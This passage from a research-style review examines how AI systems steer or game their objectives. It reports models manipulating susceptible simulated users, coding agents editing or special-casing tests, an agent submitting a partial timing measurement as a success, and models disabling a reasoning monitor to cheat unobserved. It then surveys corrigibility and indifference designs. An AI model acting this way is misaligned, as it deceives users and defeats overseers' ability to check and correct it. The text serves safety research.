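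Shafayat and colleagues ran this comparison and found that training with labels from the original model was much more stable and reached similar performance. Since these frozen labels also contained many mistakes, this is fairly good evidence that the collapse came from letting the labels change during training. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced far less of the update that true labels would have given.

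The incentive here differs slightly from the one in Cake or Death. Full agreement on any single problem earns 1 whatever the answer is, so no answer has a higher attainable value than another. A constant answer is easier to learn because one change to the shared parameters produces agreement on every problem, whereas solving the problems takes separate work on each. Consistent with this, Shafayat and colleagues found that training on only the easiest third of the competition problems greatly delayed the collapse.

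Researchers call this failure reward hacking, which is a fair description if the objective is agreement itself. But designers use the vote as evidence of the correct answer, and by that standard the model has changed which answer it is rewarded for giving.

### Training on users' ratings

User ratings come from outside the model, but its answers can influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler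 manipulation.

A system can increase approval by flattering only susceptible users, and this can be hard to notice. Suppose 70% of users approve of an honest reply, while a flattering reply wins approval from 90% of the susceptible 2% but only 40% of the rest. Flattering everyone would lower the average approval rate to 41%. Flattering only the susceptible users raises it from 70% to 70.4%, which is enough for training to favour the behaviour but too little for anyone to spot in the average.

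In this experiment the ratings were the reward, and the simulated users rated the same way throughout, so the models were exploiting a fixed objective. The same behaviour would become rigging if developers treated such ratings as evidence of what users want and refitted a reward model to them. Developers could check the ratings by asking users again later. Someone who is falsely told that their flight is booked may give a good rating at the time and a very different one at the airport.

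A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is unclear from this case how much the ratings contributed. The case also looks more like reward-model error than rigging, since users may prefer agreeable answers. To establish rigging, we would need evidence that the model's own answers had changed how people rated later ones.

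### Recommenders that change their audience

A recommender system can make its goal easier to satisfy by changing what people like. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a Q-learning agent to recommend media to simulated users. The agent consistently learned to polarise users with early recommendations because later recommendations that catered to their polarised views then succeeded more often.

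Imagine a reader with varied interests who clicks on 40% of a system's best guesses. If the system recommends a single topic 20 times, the reader clicks on only 20% of those items, but afterwards clicks on 80% of items about that topic. Across 100 recommendations, the system gets 68 clicks by narrowing the reader's interests and 40 by leaving them alone. Narrowing gets more clicks only if the system plans more than 30 recommendations ahead. Engineers could therefore train the same system with a much shorter horizon and see whether the behaviour disappears, although a system with a short horizon may still change people by accident.

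If a recommender's objective is clicks, changing a reader's tastes to get more of them is exploitation, because the system changes the reader but not its own goal, as in the formal account of changing preferences. If the system instead infers what the reader wants from their clicks and adopts that as its goal, changing their tastes also changes the goal it learns, so it is rigging its learning. Comparing the reader's tastes with those of similar people who used a different recommender would help show which changes the system caused.

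In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy in simulation. They predicted how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalised it for causing changes outside a range they considered safe. The penalised systems avoided making users more predictable and still kept them engaged. In both studies the researchers wrote the rules for how users' tastes change, so the simulations show that a learning algorithm can find a strategy for changing tastes if one exists. They do not show how easily a real recommender could change real people's tastes.

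### Mistaking a means for an end

A learned reward can favour an easy goal even when the agent did not influence the data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that must pass through a stepping stone to reach its goal. The agent starts in a waiting state and has a small chance of moving to the stepping stone at each step. The stepping stone gives a reward of −1, and the agent can either stay there or continue to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward and returns the agent to the waiting state.

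Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Under that function, completing the cycle earns 1.05 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward for the stepping stone above about 1.01, roughly 1% of the goal's value, would have the same effect.

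This error can come from the way engineers fit rewards to people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips often prefers the one that leaves the agent in a better position, even if nothing valuable has happened yet. The standard method assumes that people judge clips only by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge them by what they expect to follow, the fitted reward for each state equals its expected future value plus a constant. More comparisons of the same kind won't correct the error.

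Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could keep collecting reward for progress indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues' formal result covers only their three-state example, and they expect real reward models to mix means and ends less neatly.

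This is a bias in the estimate, and the agent exploits it. It isn't steering, because engineers could fit the same faulty function to recordings made before the agent existed. Letting the agent help produce new data might reduce the error. If raters see long clips of the agent standing on the ladder, they may come to prefer clips in which it moves on, and the refitted reward model will give the top rung a lower reward. Short clips would help much less, because a rater who assumes the agent is about to carry on will still think the top rung is a good place to be.

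## Do language models choose the reading that is easiest to satisfy?

If a language model favours goals that are easy to satisfy, it should interpret a vague instruction in the way it can best carry out. Models often do less than their users wanted, but we can't tell why from that alone.

### A controlled test of interpretation

Suppose the photo assistant's owner writes "get the photos ready for the party", and half of people surveyed take this to mean sorting by date while the other half take it to mean adding captions. An experimenter sends the assistant this message many times but changes how hard each job is. In one version the dates are missing, so sorting is slow. In the other the names are missing, so captioning is slow. If the assistant captions in the first version and sorts in the second, its interpretation depends on which job is easier.

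The experimenter would need to repeat the survey for each version, because the difficulty of a task can change what a message is likely to mean. For example, someone who knows that captions take a week is unlikely to want them by this evening.

Without further controls, a model that can't do the harder job would look the same as one that avoids it. For example, an assistant might read a request as captioning photographs half the time and as sorting them the other half, whatever the difficulty. If it succeeds at captioning in only 40% of its attempts and sorts the photographs when it fails, 80% of runs would end with sorted photographs. If better software raised its success rate to 90%, that figure would fall to 55%, and the assistant would seem to be choosing readings by difficulty even though its choices hadn't changed.

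To rule this out, the experimenter can explicitly ask for captions in a second set of runs. If the assistant still sorts in 60% of those, its inability to write captions explains the original 80%. The experimenter should also ask the assistant what the message probably means, without asking it to do the task, because it can only have chosen the easier reading over the second one if it recognised both.

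Inability can have a large effect on the results. In *Anchor* (2026), coding agents had five attempts at each business-planning task. They solved 70.5% of the easy tasks at least once, but only 22.3% of the hard ones. Across all the types of agent tested, performance fell mainly because agents broke explicit constraints. An observer could mistake this for a decision to treat the constraints as optional. The experimenter also needs many runs of each version, because an agent with an ambiguous instruction may follow different reasonable strategies from run to run, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out.

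As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied how hard two readings of an instruction are to carry out while keeping their plausibility fixed. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) compares how often models take shortcuts on easy, medium and hard science problems, but it varies difficulty between problems rather than between readings of one instruction.

### Loopholes

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) reports the closest controlled experiment. It gave models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request. For example, a model had to keep as many gold rings as it could while complying with users, and a user asked for "some" of them. All but the smallest models always answered correctly, when asked, that the user wanted more than one ring. Yet Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one item in 318 of 480 similar trials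 with various objects.

A model might do this because it always takes "some" to mean one. Choi and colleagues tested for such fixed habits in a second experiment, using tax rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on which two conditions are grouped together. They paired each case with another in which the two tax rates were swapped, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would gain in one case and lose in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B exploited these ambiguities more than other models, changing their reading to suit the rates.

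This is good evidence that a model's reading can depend on what it stands to gain. But the experimenters set the goal, so the models didn't choose it for being easy. Choi and colleagues also varied how much a model would give up by being generous, using stocks of 10 to 10,000 items and objects from paper clips to sports cars. The models that exploited the loophole gave away one item regardless, which looks more like following a rule to give the minimum than weighing the loss. None of the choices required any work either, because the model only had to name a number.

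### Tests that contradict the specification

Programmers usually give a coding model a written specification and a set of tests, and the model may treat either as the real goal. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made the two conflict. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected answer in the tests, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told models to follow the specification and to stop if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass the tests only by disobeying these instructions.

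On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off versions of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

On conflicting versions of the shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. Because the wording of the instructions had such a large effect, the controlled test would have to match the plausibility of the two readings closely. A small imbalance could hide an effect of difficulty or produce a false one.

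Zhong and colleagues also let models stop and flag the task for a person. This reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting software tasks from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Flagging ended the run at once, so the result doesn't show whether the models flagged tasks to avoid cheating or to avoid work.

Models cheated more often when the original task was easier. This is only weak evidence against a preference for easy goals, because in a large codebase a harder task can also make cheating harder, and because following the specification never passed the altered tests, no matter how easy the specification was to follow.

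More recent models still cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on offensive cybersecurity tasks, and 21 cheated under the standard instructions. Zhong and colleagues had found that stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer study found no systematic link between cheating and capability, and neither did the UK's AI Security Institute. If models cheated only because they couldn't do the task honestly, we would expect weaker models to cheat more.

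### Reading "all files" as "some files"

*Why do models task game?*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a case that is closer to a question of interpretation. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to add a marker file to a software project and write a script to run before each commit (a saved set of changes). The script had to check "all Python files" in a folder for type errors. The model's own commit had to pass the check, but the folder already contained 258 errors.

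In 69 of 100 runs, the model did not fix the errors. It typically wrote a script that checked only staged files (those selected for the next commit), and in its reasoning it often interpreted "all Python files" as all staged Python files. The marker file isn't a Python file, so such a script could allow the commit without checking anything.

This behaviour is consistent with a preference for easy readings, but the post reports no comparison with a folder that has few errors. Programmers often write such scripts to check only staged files because that is faster, and the model may have copied the convention. If it wrote the same script equally often with three errors as with 258, the amount of work would not explain its choice.

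A model can also reason towards the conclusion it needs. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that reinforcement learning can lead models to find reasons not to follow written instructions that conflict with their training. In another task from the forum post, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds. The computer was overloaded, and no full measurement was below the limit. The model took a partial measurement of 129 milliseconds, added a guess of 20 for the rest, and submitted the work as successful.

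### Agents that can ask

When an instruction is incomplete, an agent can ask about it instead of choosing a reading. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous, or left them out. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. Some of the results were:

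| Instructions | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 138,000 |

The last row is weak evidence about interpretation, because nobody had told the agents about the constraints. The ambiguous constraints are more relevant. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited clearly secret material but described profile-reading tools as resources for the job. A looser reading of a constraint leaves at least as many ways to finish the task, so an agent that prefers easy goals should choose it. Agents broke the intended constraints in just over half of these runs, but the wording may have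 made the looser reading seem more natural.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much agents would have gained if someone had answered their questions. Success would have risen by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were missing. These gains imply that agents asked questions in nearly a third of the runs without a goal and about 4% of those without constraints, assuming that the runs with questions would otherwise have failed and would have succeeded at the usual rate with complete instructions. Agents asked when they were stuck, but rarely when the answer could only restrict them. The theory of avoided questions predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because agents fail to notice that a constraint is missing.

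*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates these cases by sorting research agents' responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and continue, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. An agent in the second group has at least recognised that it is choosing. *LHAW* (2026) tells agents that they may ask for missing details but lets them decide whether to, so an agent that stays silent can't have thought questions were forbidden.

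Many of the errors reported in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seem to occur because models overlook relevant information. In one task, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Across 64 software and research tasks, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received a partial instruction like this instead of a complete one.

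The literal reading was easier in the checkout task, but it was also the most obvious one. Most failures came from agents that never opened the relevant record, ignored evidence they had already seen, or fixed one reported case without finding the general rule. Some failures remained even when agents were told the consequences and could try again, up to four submissions in all. An agent that had understood the harder requirement and avoided it would have had good reason to meet it after its work was rejected.

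### Why preference training discourages questions

Rating practices can make clarifying questions look worse than they are. A rater who sees only a model's first reply has to compare a finished answer with a question that hasn't led to one yet. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead shows raters the answer that each question leads to, and they judge whether it matches what they meant. Ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessarily.

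*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar problem with visible self-correction. The researchers took 50 questions and chose two correct answers to each, one direct and one that backtracked. They found that typical preference judgements favour the direct answer, so training on them discourages backtracking, even though backtracking can make reasoning more reliable.

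Raters' dislike of questions forces the model to pick a reading, but does not by itself favour the easy one. Suppose raters accept either reading of "get the photos ready" and judge only how good the result looks. They will usually prefer a fully sorted collection to one with half its captions missing. Training would then teach the model to sort the photos, even though the raters never intended to judge what the request meant.

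Asking more questions does not always help. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), the model that asked the most, an average of 6.02 questions per task, did not perform better as a result. Claude Sonnet models learned about as much from around four questions because they explored the code first. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) therefore scores models on whether they find out what the user wants and penalises them for the questions they ask.

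### Rival explanations

Even if a model's choice did follow difficulty, a preference for attainable value would not be the only possible reason:

| Explanation | What the choice should follow | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for attainable value | The score the model expects under each reading | The choice stays the same when the difficulties are swapped |
| Imitation of people | What people usually do, or find hard | The choice follows difficulties that only models have |
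| Rewards for finishing | The chance of completing the job | The model prefers a valuable unfinished job to a less valuable finished one |
| Limited effort | The amount of work | The model's effort setting makes no difference |

Imitation is hard to rule out because people also take convenient readings of instructions, and models learn from what people write. An experimenter could test for imitation with jobs that are hard for people but easy for models, such as writing 5,000 short captions from a list of names, because a model that copies people would still avoid them.

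There is some direct evidence that rewards for finishing encourage cheating. In a small version of *ImpossibleBench* from *Why do models task game?*, one of six tests wrongly required a program to say that 7 is not prime. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote code to satisfy that test more than ten times as often when it scored only by passing all six tests as when it got credit for each pass. But it did not cheat more as the partial credit got smaller, which suggests that it was avoiding total failure rather than calculating its expected score. Giving the model a way to ask the user reduced this cheating from 12.2% to 0.4%. It had little reason not to ask, since an honest program could not pass every test without help.

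A test with the photo assistant could distinguish these two explanations. Suppose its owner values a partly captioned collection at 12 and a fully sorted one at 10. An assistant that maximises attainable value would start captioning, while one that had learned to finish tasks would sort the photos.

If a model limits its effort, it should choose the shorter job even when it is certain to succeed at both. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that developers may have made models too brief by training them to avoid long answers. It also notes that small failures add up even when the model does not choose between readings. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time will follow all of ten only about 35% of the time, if the failures are independent.

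Yet current agents often do too much. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes an agent turning a simple find-and-replace job into a small audit. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that agents on high effort settings spend far more on tasks they can already solve on low ones. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents used more tokens on average with incomplete instructions than with complete ones, even when they finished less of the work. Researchers could test whether limited effort explains the preference for the shorter job by sending the same ambiguous request at several effort settings and checking whether that preference weakens as the setting rises.

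## Can the objective be designed so that steering gains nothing?

Rescaling the candidate goals removes the incentive to steer, but only until the agent's abilities change. Everitt and Hutter's consistency constraint works by forbidding some of the agent's actions. A designer can also change what the agent tries to maximise, so that ending up with an easier goal adds nothing to its score.

### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

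*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) considers an AI that people can blow up if it misbehaves. Such an AI has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or its operator. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

The same idea works for changes of goal. *Proper value learning through indifference* compares it to compensating a donor for changing charities. Suppose a donor gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. The donor loses nothing by switching to Oxfam if somebody else gives the malaria charity £9 a day. A designer can compensate an agent similarly, by adding points to its score.

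Suppose an agent is maximising $u$ and receives a signal to maximise $v$ instead. Under Armstrong's 2015 rule, its score changes from $u + C$ to

$$U = v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u] + C$$

Here $u \to v$ means that the signal gets through, $u \to u$ means that it doesn't, and $C$ collects the constants left over from earlier changes. The rule subtracts what the agent expects to score on the new goal and adds what it would have expected to score on the old one. The designer makes this comparison well defined by passing the signal through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

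Before the change, the agent therefore expects to score

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid u \to v] = \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u] + C = \mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u] + C$$

The value of the new goal cancels out. Suppose the photo assistant is deleting duplicates, a job worth 6 by the end of the afternoon, and its owner is about to switch it to sorting or captions. It expects 10 − 10 + 6 = 6 if it is switched to sorting and 4 − 4 + 6 = 6 if it is switched to captions, so it gains nothing by searching old messages for a mention of sorting. The scale of the goals doesn't matter either, because if the designer multiplied the value of captions by ten, the rule would subtract 40 instead of 4.

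After the change, the two compensating terms are constants. They no longer affect the assistant's choices, so it does its new job as well as it can.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

The cancellation also removes good reasons to care about a future goal. Suppose the assistant is deleting duplicates and knows that its owner will soon ask for captions. It could raise its score for deleting duplicates from 6 to 6.1 by also deleting the list of names it would need for captions. Captions would then be worth 0 instead of 4, but the rule would also subtract 0 instead of 4. The assistant's total would therefore rise from 6 to 6.1, so it deletes the list. Armstrong accepts that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, because indifference requires this.

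An indifferent agent also won't sacrifice anything to learn its goal. A well-behaved Bayesian assistant would ask its owner which job to do if the penalty for asking was less than 2 points. An indifferent one won't ask if the question delays its current job at all. Armstrong suggests that designers could add a separate preference for learning. This would upset the exact balance, but by an amount they could calculate.

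In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined a simple version of the problem, in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch between two utility functions as the most basic form of value learning from observation. Soares and colleagues compensated the agent so that it expected the same score whether or not anyone pressed the button. They proved that it would not accept even a small loss to change the chance of a press.

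Soares and colleagues also proved that an indifferent agent would not accept even a small loss to remain able to shut down. In their example, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If programming the machines to stop when someone presses the shutdown button takes slightly longer, the agent leaves that feature out. Similarly, an indifferent value learner has no reason to maintain the system through which people update its goals, or to build that system into its successors. Soares and colleagues thought that Armstrong's version of indifference avoided this failure, but Armstrong mentions it as a problem that a small change to the rule might resolve.

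Soares and colleagues found another flaw in their own version. Suppose an agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10. Their rule makes a press worth as much as no press, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that can't reach its button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad luck, so that people press the button.

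One suggestion is that counterfactual reasoning might solve this. A random device like Armstrong's seems to work in the coin example. The rule would then compare a press with an accidental failure of the signal. After tails, the agent would have scored 0 if the signal had failed, so using the arm would gain it nothing.

Designers must also specify which goal changes the agent should accept. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that the agent would not resist a saboteur. Armstrong replied that the agent would be indifferent only to the kinds of change its designers had listed, such as certain conversations with certain people, and would resist others.

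Later work has tried to give agents a reason to protect their safety mechanisms. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer that agents have an incentive to preserve, though strong enough hostile forces could still break it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety goals, such as keeping the off switch working, strictly above the agent's task, so no gain on the task can outweigh them and designers don't have to balance the two.

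Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, in a paper revised in August 2026, lets the agent refuse updates at no cost but doesn't reward it for refusing. The agent receives

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

where $a_0$ means taking action $a$ while refusing updates, $a_1$ means taking it while accepting them, and $Q$ is the predicted long-run reward under the original goal. The agent always gets the reward it would have expected if it had refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts.

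Suppose a robot on its way to a target may receive a signal to shut down. It expects to score 9 if it goes straight there and refuses to shut down, 8 if it makes a detour to disable the signal, and 5 if it goes straight there and accepts. Now suppose that accepting instead earns the score the robot would have expected from refusing, plus a bonus of 0.1. Going straight and accepting then scores 9.1, while making the detour and accepting scores 8.1, so the robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Its reward doesn't depend on any new goal that people might give it, so it has no reason to steer them towards an easy one.

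Hudson proves that this transformation doesn't reduce performance before the first update request. An extension penalises the agent for creating successors that would resist updates, which addresses the gap in the building-site example. But designers have to know which actions create such successors.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using *ImpossibleBench* coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The models knew a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found a plan to cheat, and they had a way to disable it. When told to pass the tests, they disabled it in 73% of runs. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it in 1%. They still cheated in 92% of runs, because the transformation leaves the original goal intact. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but Hudson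 has not yet trained a language model on one.

### Learning from what would have happened

Indifference makes an agent unconcerned about which goal it receives, whereas counterfactual learning gives it a goal that it can't change but still has a reason to discover. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. But if it's told to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write its own reward function and put that inside.

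They could instead tell the agent to maximise the reward function that somebody would have written in an hour's time if they had never turned it on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what that person would have written.

This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy $\pi$. For each environment $\mu$, the agent works out what would have happened under that policy and what the original learning process $\rho$ would have concluded:

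$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't change its goal. The default policy only defines the goal, and the agent doesn't have to follow it. In the grid-world experiments, the comparison agent's default was to walk to the mother, but it skipped the walk when it already knew her answer.

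The choice of default can determine the goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a default of asking the father makes medicine the right career. If the default is to go straight for the money, neither parent answers, and the original rule leaves each career with a probability of 1/2. The agent then has nothing to learn and cannot influence its goal, but the goal is useless because the agent always takes the money, even if both parents would have said "doctor".

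Designers also need to define the imagined situation precisely. If people had never turned the agent on, they might have had no reason to write anything in the envelope, or they might have turned on a similar agent that wrote the note itself.

The agent then has to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Everitt and colleagues explain in their work on reward tampering that it can learn to do this if causes have the same effects in the real and imagined situations. Designers therefore don't have to tell the agent how to interpret answers it has manipulated, which is an advantage over direct Bayesian learning.

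But the agent may ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. Suppose the photo assistant's default is to ask its owner one question and then wait. While sorting, it discovers that most of the pictures come from a stranger's wedding, and the owner, on learning this, tells it to stop. Under the default, the owner would not have found out and would still have wanted the pictures sorted, so the assistant carries on.

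Yang and Yeung address a similar problem in *Resist and Update* (2026), which studies language models that change their answers under pressure. They estimate what a model would have answered without the pressure and hold the model to that answer, while still letting new evidence change the answer. When they trained a model only to resist pressure, it almost stopped responding to evidence. Their method protects a model's answers rather than its goals.

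Any learning process that designers can revise while it runs is still likely to be riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent has an uninfluenceable learning process and plans as if nobody will ever change it. The agent then has no reason to stop its designers from replacing the process, or to encourage them to replace it.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to make agents ignore the prospect of being interrupted. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that their guarantee covers only certain learning algorithms, and only what those algorithms learn in the long run. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its goal, while some versions of a related algorithm, SARSA, may take them into account.

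### Tracing the paths from action to reward

A causal influence diagram can show whether a design leaves the agent a reason to tamper with feedback. It represents the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an agent has an incentive to control something if, were it able to choose how to influence that thing without affecting anything else, the choice would matter to it. The agent can have such an incentive only if arrows lead from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

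Everitt and colleagues apply this test to their rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent does best by setting both rewards to 1 and collecting everything. The diagram contains the path

$$\text{action} \to \text{later reward function} \to \text{reward}$$

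which shows that the agent may have a reason to tamper with the reward function.

Direct Bayesian learning, which assistance games use, removes this path. The reward depends on the user's actual preferences, and no arrow leads to those from the agent's actions. The agent can still influence the user's feedback, but feedback affects the reward only by informing the agent's later decisions:

$$\text{action} \to \text{feedback} \to \text{later action} \to \text{reward}$$

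The agent's only reason to influence the feedback is therefore to make that feedback more informative. The same is true of counterfactual learning, whose diagram includes a second copy of the world where the agent follows the default policy.

This conclusion assumes that feedback does not affect the outside world directly, reveals nothing useful except what the user wants, and is not part of what the agent is rewarded for. For example, if the owner's replies also tended to reveal useful passwords, the photo assistant would have another reason to provoke them.

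Even giving an agent a reason to seek better information can be dangerous, because it might forcefully interrogate someone to find out what they want. Designers who use direct Bayesian learning must still specify how feedback depends on preferences, because an agent that never observes the true rewards can't learn this itself.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. If the designer forgets to draw an arrow, an unsafe design may look safe.

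*MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a training method in which an agent looks only one step ahead and an overseer judges whether each step is good for the longer term. The agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval of its present step. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), researchers have also used causal models to define when an AI system is honest, deceptive or manipulative.

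### Ignoring gains through a protected variable

When designers can't remove a path from the world, they can sometimes leave it out of the agent's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for what it calls delicate parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. It is hard to say which beliefs an agent should promote, and the agent could easily do harm by manipulating them.

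The designer picks a default action $\bar a$, and the agent evaluates each possible action $a$ as if the delicate variable $Z$ would develop as it would have under the default:

$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,]$$

The agent still takes account of its effects on everything else.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way scores 1 and the short way scores 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the designer protects the person's position, the agent evaluates the plan to push them as if they were still on the path, so it expects to score 0 and takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

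The same method would stop the AI from converting Bob to conspiracy theories. If designers protect his beliefs and make leaving him alone the default, the AI judges whatever it shows him by his original values, so it leaves him alone. But if somebody else converts him, the AI will start showing him conspiracy theories, just as the other agent takes the short way after an accident.

The designer of a value learner could protect the learned reward function. Farquhar and colleagues describe the counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues as a special case of their own method.

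They also tested path-specific objectives on simulated recommender systems. Users became more interested in whatever topics the systems showed them, and copies of the most successful systems periodically replaced the least successful. This favoured systems that made their users more predictable. To protect users' preferences, the researchers then scored the systems in three ways: as if preferences had stayed the same, as if each user had become slightly more interested in their favourite topic, or as if users had received random recommendations. Each method reduced the change in preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

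Users' preferences still changed, and some change occurred even when a system chose articles at random. An agent can affect a protected variable without any motive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for variables that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm, and acknowledge that this is hard to prove.

The required predictions are also hard to check. When they cover more than one step, they may have to treat the same event as responding to the agent's real action along one path and to the default action along another. No experiment can produce both responses at once, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how the world works.

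### What designers have to specify

Suppose the photo assistant can ask its owner a neutral question or a slightly shorter leading question that always gets the answer "sorting". An indifferent assistant gains nothing from that answer, but it still asks the leading question if doing so saves time. An assistant with a path-specific objective that protects the owner's answer does the same.

A Bayesian assistant prefers the neutral question if the difference in length is small, because it wants to know what its owner really wants. It must already know that people tend to agree with leading questions. A counterfactual assistant whose default is to ask the neutral question also prefers it, unless it can predict the reply. These two designs give the assistant a reason to get a truthful answer, but they require more from the designer:

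| Design | What designers must specify | What can happen if they get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Which events may change the goal | The agent resists a proper correction or accepts a saboteur's |
| Hudson's transformation | The channels for updates, and which actions create new agents | The agent builds a successor that resists updates |
| Direct Bayesian learning | A prior over goals, and how people's behaviour depends on them, even under pressure | The agent takes a manipulated answer as sincere |
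| Counterfactual learning | A default policy, and what each term in its definition means | The agent pursues the wrong goal and ignores corrections |
| Path-specific objective | Which variables to protect, and how they would develop by default | The agent exploits a variable that the designers left out |

A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* argues that indifference suits an early AI because designers can point the AI to an input field long before they can safely define what a person truly wants. It would then have no incentive to tamper with the field, but its designers would have to keep the field working themselves.

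## Can the way feedback is gathered remove the opportunity?

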